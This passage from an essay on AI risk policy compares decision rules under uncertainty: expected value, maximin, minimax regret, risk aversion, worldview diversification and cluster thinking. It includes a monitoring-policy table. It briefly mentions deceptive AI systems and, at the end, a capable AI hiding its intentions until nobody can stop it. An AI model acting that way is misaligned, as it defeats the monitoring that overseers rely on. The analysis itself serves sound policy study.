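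Effort can therefore do the most good in one world even when most of the harm lies in the other. An equal proportional cut is worth 26 times as much in the pessimistic world, but there is no reason to expect the same effort to achieve equal cuts in both. Ordinary engineering might well halve a small risk of accidents. Harriet is an extreme case because most of her total risk comes from the view on which a runaway system is inevitable, and if it is inevitable, nothing she does can lower that part. All the risk she can reduce comes from her other views, almost all of it from the one on which safeguards have a chance.

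Side effects in the benign world also matter a lot, because each point of risk there adds 19 times as much to the mean as a point in the pessimistic world. Strict rules that lowered the pessimistic risk from 50% to 45% would lower the mean by 0.25 points. If the same rules raised the benign risk by about 0.26 points, perhaps by delaying a technology that could stop a pandemic, they would cancel that gain. Anyone who looked only at the pessimistic world, because it supplies nearly all of the harm, would miss this.

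Some measures help in one world and do harm in the other. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* describes a research programme meant to cover scenarios in which safety is easy as well as ones in which it is extremely difficult. One critic objects that these scenarios call for conflicting actions. If deceptive systems are easy to spot and safe behaviour comes almost by default, scaling up models quickly is fine. If not, it may be a disaster. Suppose rapid scaling brought a benefit worth 0.5% of what is at stake in the benign world, and raised the risk in the pessimistic world from 50% to 60%. If the pessimistic world had a weight *w* of 5%, the expected harm (0.5%) would slightly exceed the expected benefit (0.475%). At 4%, the benefit would be larger. The decision therefore depends on *w*, even if both people agree that the danger lies in the pessimistic world.

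### Three ways to split the same risk

In the earlier urn game, the player had a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball however the organiser arranged the urns. The commenter on Froolow's essay who devised the game gave three arrangements, and they differ in which measures are worth taking:

| Arrangement of the urns | Gain from halving the odds of a dangerous ball in every urn | Gain from making the worse urn a fifth less likely |
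|---|---|---|
| Two urns, with 9.9% and 10.1% dangerous balls | 4.7 points | 0.02 points |
| Two urns, with 19% and 1% | 4.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Ten urns, one with 99.1% and nine with 0.1% | 0.1 points | 2.0 points |

In the third arrangement, the organiser's choice of urn nearly determines the result, so a measure that affects that choice is at its most valuable, while one that affects only the draw comes too late.

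Froolow's distribution, with its many low-risk worlds and few high-risk ones, looks like the third arrangement. The commenter points out that the case for valuing safety work at less than the mean suggests assumes the work cannot change which world we are in. That case is that most worlds don't need the work and the rest are hard to save. Suppose a quarter of experts say that safe systems will be no harder to build than unsafe ones, and three-quarters say they will be much harder. If the difficulty is a fixed fact about the technology, there may be little to do about it. But the experts may instead disagree about who will be able to build advanced AI. If so, a policy that limited who can build it would change the odds, because large laboratories could afford safety teams that small groups could not. The survey doesn't show which reading is correct.

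A person should split the risk by factors that the action being considered cannot change. For a small company, the kind of AI that the industry builds is one such factor. A treaty between governments might influence it by discouraging systems that pursue goals of their own, which would make *w* partly a matter of policy. Lowering *w* from 5% to 4% would reduce the mean by 0.5 points, as much as lowering *q* from 50% to 40%.

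A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argued that the risk from AI cannot be estimated on the assumption that nobody tries to reduce it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect them, and climate scientists can estimate warming assuming nobody cuts emissions for the climate's sake. But AI companies make their systems controllable partly in order to sell them. The reader concluded that probabilities of AI catastrophe are entirely useless. That seems too strong, since a decision needs only the difference in risk between two courses of action, but a published figure such as 5% does not give that difference.

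*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most work on catastrophic scenarios remains qualitative, with few ways to assign probabilities to scenarios or compare policies. One method it reviews is the Bayesian network, a map of which events depend on which others, with a probability for each link. A Bayesian network can represent an intervention at a particular link, as the urn example requires, but it is hard to get reliable probabilities for the links from experts.

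### Rules that do not maximise expected value

Some people reject the mean because they do not think anyone should maximise expected value when so much is uncertain. The alternatives give very different answers in the running example. The table shows the most that a government should pay, under each rule, for a precaution that removes the whole risk:

| Rule | Highest price at a weight of 5% | Highest price at a weight of one in a million |
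|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Act on the more probable view | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Avoid the worst possible outcome | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Minimise the largest regret on either view | 25% | 25% |
| Assume the weight could be twice as high, and plan for that | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk-weighted expected utility, moderately averse | 3.9% | 0.15% |

Maximin, the rule of avoiding the worst outcome, ignores probabilities. It would have the government pay nearly any price for the precaution, even if everyone accepted the benign view, because a catastrophe is still possible on that view. Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option on the same view. If the precaution costs 20%, buying it brings a regret of 19.9% on the benign view, and not buying it brings a regret of 30% on the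 pessimistic one, so this rule favours buying. Both rules give the same answer whether the pessimistic view has a weight of 5% or one in a million, so they are more extreme than expected value in the cases where people worry about fanaticism.

A worst-case rule also needs someone to decide which cases to include. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies such a rule to uncertainty about how productive safety research is. A regulator promises to keep the chance of catastrophe below roughly 1% a month and to delay no milestone by more than a year. Both promises must hold at every level of productivity that the regulator cannot rule out. In the paper's scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. At the paper's central estimate of productivity, this takes at least 17 months with all computing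 power devoted to safety, and development may last at most 30 months. If research is less than 57% as productive as that estimate, no policy can keep both promises.

In the paper, a policy designed for research only slightly more productive than that minimum cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator knew that the central estimate was right, a policy of the same kind could reduce that loss to 4.1%, a saving of about nine percentage points. But a regulator who can't rule out very weak research can make no guarantee, and deciding what to rule out is in effect a judgement about probabilities.

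Ambiguity aversion is a milder response. An ambiguity-averse person dislikes not knowing the odds, and prefers the laboratory's coin to the friend's coin even when both have an 80% chance of heads. In one simple version, the person considers every weight that seems reasonable and judges each option by the weight that makes it look worst. If the weight could be as high as 10%, the person would pay up to 5.1% for the precaution. This gives the pessimistic view more influence, but the person would still pay almost nothing if the highest reasonable weight were tiny.

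Risk aversion depends on the overall probability of each outcome, not on how someone arrived at that probability. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak with the example of a birdwatcher choosing between two reserves. At one she is certain to see 49 new species, and at the other she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second has the higher average, but it seems reasonable to choose the first.

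Buchak's theory allows for this. It starts with the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. For a moderately risk-averse person, the function might raise the probability to the power 1.5. The 50% chance of 100 species is then worth about as much as 35 species for certain. In the running example, the 97.4% chance of avoiding catastrophe becomes 96.1%, so doing nothing is as bad as a certain loss of 3.9%.

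But risk aversion doesn't always favour protecting humanity. Pettigrew considers four futures: a billion happy years, a billion miserable ones, something in between, and extinction within a century. He gives the happy future a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the miserable one 1 in 10 million, and supposes that preventing extinction raises both in proportion. Expected value strongly favours preventing extinction. With the power of 1.5, the weight on the happy future falls to about 1 in 32 million and the weight on the miserable one rises to about 1 in 7 million. Preventing extinction then counts as making things worse, and the rule would even favour a charity that hastened extinction.

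Pettigrew expects many readers to respond by rejecting the assumptions, in particular that the value of the future is total happiness minus suffering, but he doesn't take a position himself. For AI, the result means that risk aversion strengthens the case for precautions only if catastrophe is the worst outcome considered. Someone whose pessimistic view includes lasting misery under the control of machines would have to ask which precautions prevent that as well as extinction.

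Governments also have to decide whose attitude to risk to use. Pettigrew imagines a climber leading seven others on the same rope. A fall would seriously injure everyone. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the cautious when the choice could cause serious harm. He does not give the cautious a veto, since he thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable people think the dangers are too great.

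### Spending by worldview

Someone with a budget can divide it among several views. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky explained why the philanthropic funder he then ran, now called Coefficient Giving, spends large sums on several worldviews at once. He defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, such as helping the global poor, improving the lives of farm animals or preventing global catastrophes.

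He acknowledges a strong case against the policy. If one worldview offers 10,000 times as much good as the others, even a 1% chance that it is right makes it the best use of the money. Tail dominance follows from the same arithmetic. He also doesn't think a funder should avoid the risk of achieving nothing, since failing to do good is not like going bankrupt. This applies to the running example, where the precaution has a 97.4% chance of preventing nothing.

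Karnofsky's case for diversifying relies on diminishing returns. Suppose that ten times the money does only twice as much good, and that a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good when spent on the best of ten worldviews and 1 unit when spent on any of the others. Spending the whole budget on the best one does 10 units of good, while dividing it equally does 5 + 9, or 14. Karnofsky says that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude.

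We can apply the same returns to the two views of AI if we assume that a given sum would remove the same fraction of the risk on either one. The pessimistic view has 5% of the weight and the benign view has 95%, but the risk is 500 times higher on the pessimistic view. Spending in proportion to the weights achieves only 44% of the risk reduction that the best division would. Splitting the money equally achieves 84%, and spending it all on the pessimistic view achieves 99%. Diminishing returns are therefore a weak reason to spend by weight when the two views differ this much about the risk.

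Karnofsky's other main argument is about fairness between people. If people with different values had to agree on how to use money before knowing which of them would be rich, they might agree that the rich one should fund some of everyone's priorities. By his figures, the rich person would still achieve at least half of what they otherwise could, while the others would gain far more. Sceptics and pessimists about AI could make the same agreement, but this supports sharing money between people, not one person following the weights they give to different views.

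The more recent *Worldview Diversification*, from Coefficient Giving, puts most emphasis on values. It holds that worldviews may have no common scale, so it divides money among them by how credible each seems and accepts that this will not maximise good by any single standard. This is a reasonable way to choose between helping people and helping chickens, but the case for it is weaker here because the benign and pessimistic views of AI differ about facts. The death of humanity is equally bad on both views, so their expected harms are on the same scale.

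Separate budgets can also be wasteful. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) argues that moving money between them might produce strictly better outcomes, although finding such moves would require more work on comparing causes. Suppose the benign view's budget prevents one expected death from AI per $10,000, while the pessimistic view's budget could prevent one per $1,000. Moving money from the first to the second would save more lives by a standard both views accept. According to the essay, letting worldviews trade with one another would probably fix this, but would only patch a deeper problem.

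### Limiting the influence of one view

In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), GiveWell, which recommends charities, defends cluster thinking, a way of making decisions that would directly block tail dominance. Cluster thinking combines the recommendations of several perspectives, weighting each by how robust the perspective is, meaning how likely it is to survive more information and reflection. Sequence thinking instead puts every consideration into one calculation and accepts the result.

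In one example, one charity vaccinates children and another does research that might help people settle in space. Someone using sequence thinking cuts the estimate for the space charity by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn for various doubts. That leaves 1/8,000 of the original estimate, but the space charity still comes out ahead because the original was so large. Under cluster thinking, a very uncertain claim that one cause is 100,000 times better than another counts no more than a claim that it is 10 times better.

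In the running example, the pessimistic view would have the same limited influence whether it implied a risk of 50% or 100%, and whether it implied eight billion deaths or trillions. The record of past inventions and expert opinion would also count. The rule has no formula, so it doesn't set a maximum price, but it would probably justify a cheap precaution but not one that disrupted the economy. Unlike a probability cut-off, it can limit the influence of a view that has substantial weight, if that weight is a guess.

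GiveWell's best argument is that one missing or mistaken number can badly distort a long calculation. If a plan needs ten things to be true and the planner gives each a probability of at least 50% when one of them should be 1 in 100,000, the plan's estimated chance of success is far too high. This is a good reason to doubt that a particular precaution will work as hoped, but a weaker reason to dismiss the risk. As Ord and colleagues showed, allowing for errors in an argument for safety usually raises a very low estimate of the risk.

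GiveWell admits that cluster thinking can give strange results, such as treating "this charity is better run" as equal in importance to "this charity's goal is 200 billion times as important". It also says the two methods agree when the expected-value calculation is robust enough. So the disagreement about AI depends on how robust the 5% is. An upper limit on a view's influence makes sense if the figure is little more than a guess. The limit should rise if good evidence accumulates, but cluster thinking has no rule for how quickly.

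### Policies for both worlds

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. Their main reason is that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their probabilities. They don't object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions.

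The 1% precaution fails their test because, on the benign view, it costs ten times what it saves. For restrictive policies, the test amounts to acting on the benign view alone, so it would allow a cost of at most 0.1%. That is acceptable to someone who thinks the pessimistic view deserves no weight, but anyone who gives it even a 2% weight and follows the test accepts a larger expected loss in return for a policy that is easier to defend in public.

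Overestimating the risk can also waste resources. Carpenter and colleagues ask what would happen if a regulator banned or delayed AI because it greatly exaggerated the probability or severity of an event. Suppose the regulator takes a precaution because it believes the weight is 5%, but the evidence supports 0.1%. It wastes about 0.85% of what is at stake. If it does nothing and the evidence supports 20%, it loses about 9%. The second mistake is far worse, but only because the precaution costs so little. If the precaution cost 10%, taking it when the evidence supports 0.1% would waste almost 10%, and doing nothing when the evidence supports 20% would lose less than 0.1%.

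Several readers of the essay objected that uncertainty can support either side, and one wanted the test to require that a policy also work well if the risk is high. Doing nothing is also a policy, and it fails that version of the test because it accepts a 50% risk in the pessimistic scenario. Another reader argued, conversely, that restricting AI could have enormous downsides that nobody seems to be counting.

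A policy that responds to evidence may do reasonably well in both worlds. Suppose the government spends 0.05% on monitoring, which in the pessimistic world has an 80% chance of giving a clear warning in time to buy the 1% precaution, and in the benign world gives no false alarms:

| Policy | Loss if the benign view is right | Loss if the pessimistic view is right | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
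| Do nothing | 0.1% | 50% | 2.6% |
| Buy the precaution now | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Monitor, and buy it after a warning | 0.15% | 10.9% | 0.7% |

Monitoring has the lowest expected loss, and it comes close to passing Narayanan and Kapoor's test because little is lost if the risk is negligible. But it leaves a much larger risk in the pessimistic world than acting at once, and its advantage depends on the 80% chance of a timely warning. If that chance is below about 67%, taking the precaution now is better on average. Pessimists who expect a capable AI to hide its intentions until nobody can stop it would put the chance far lower.
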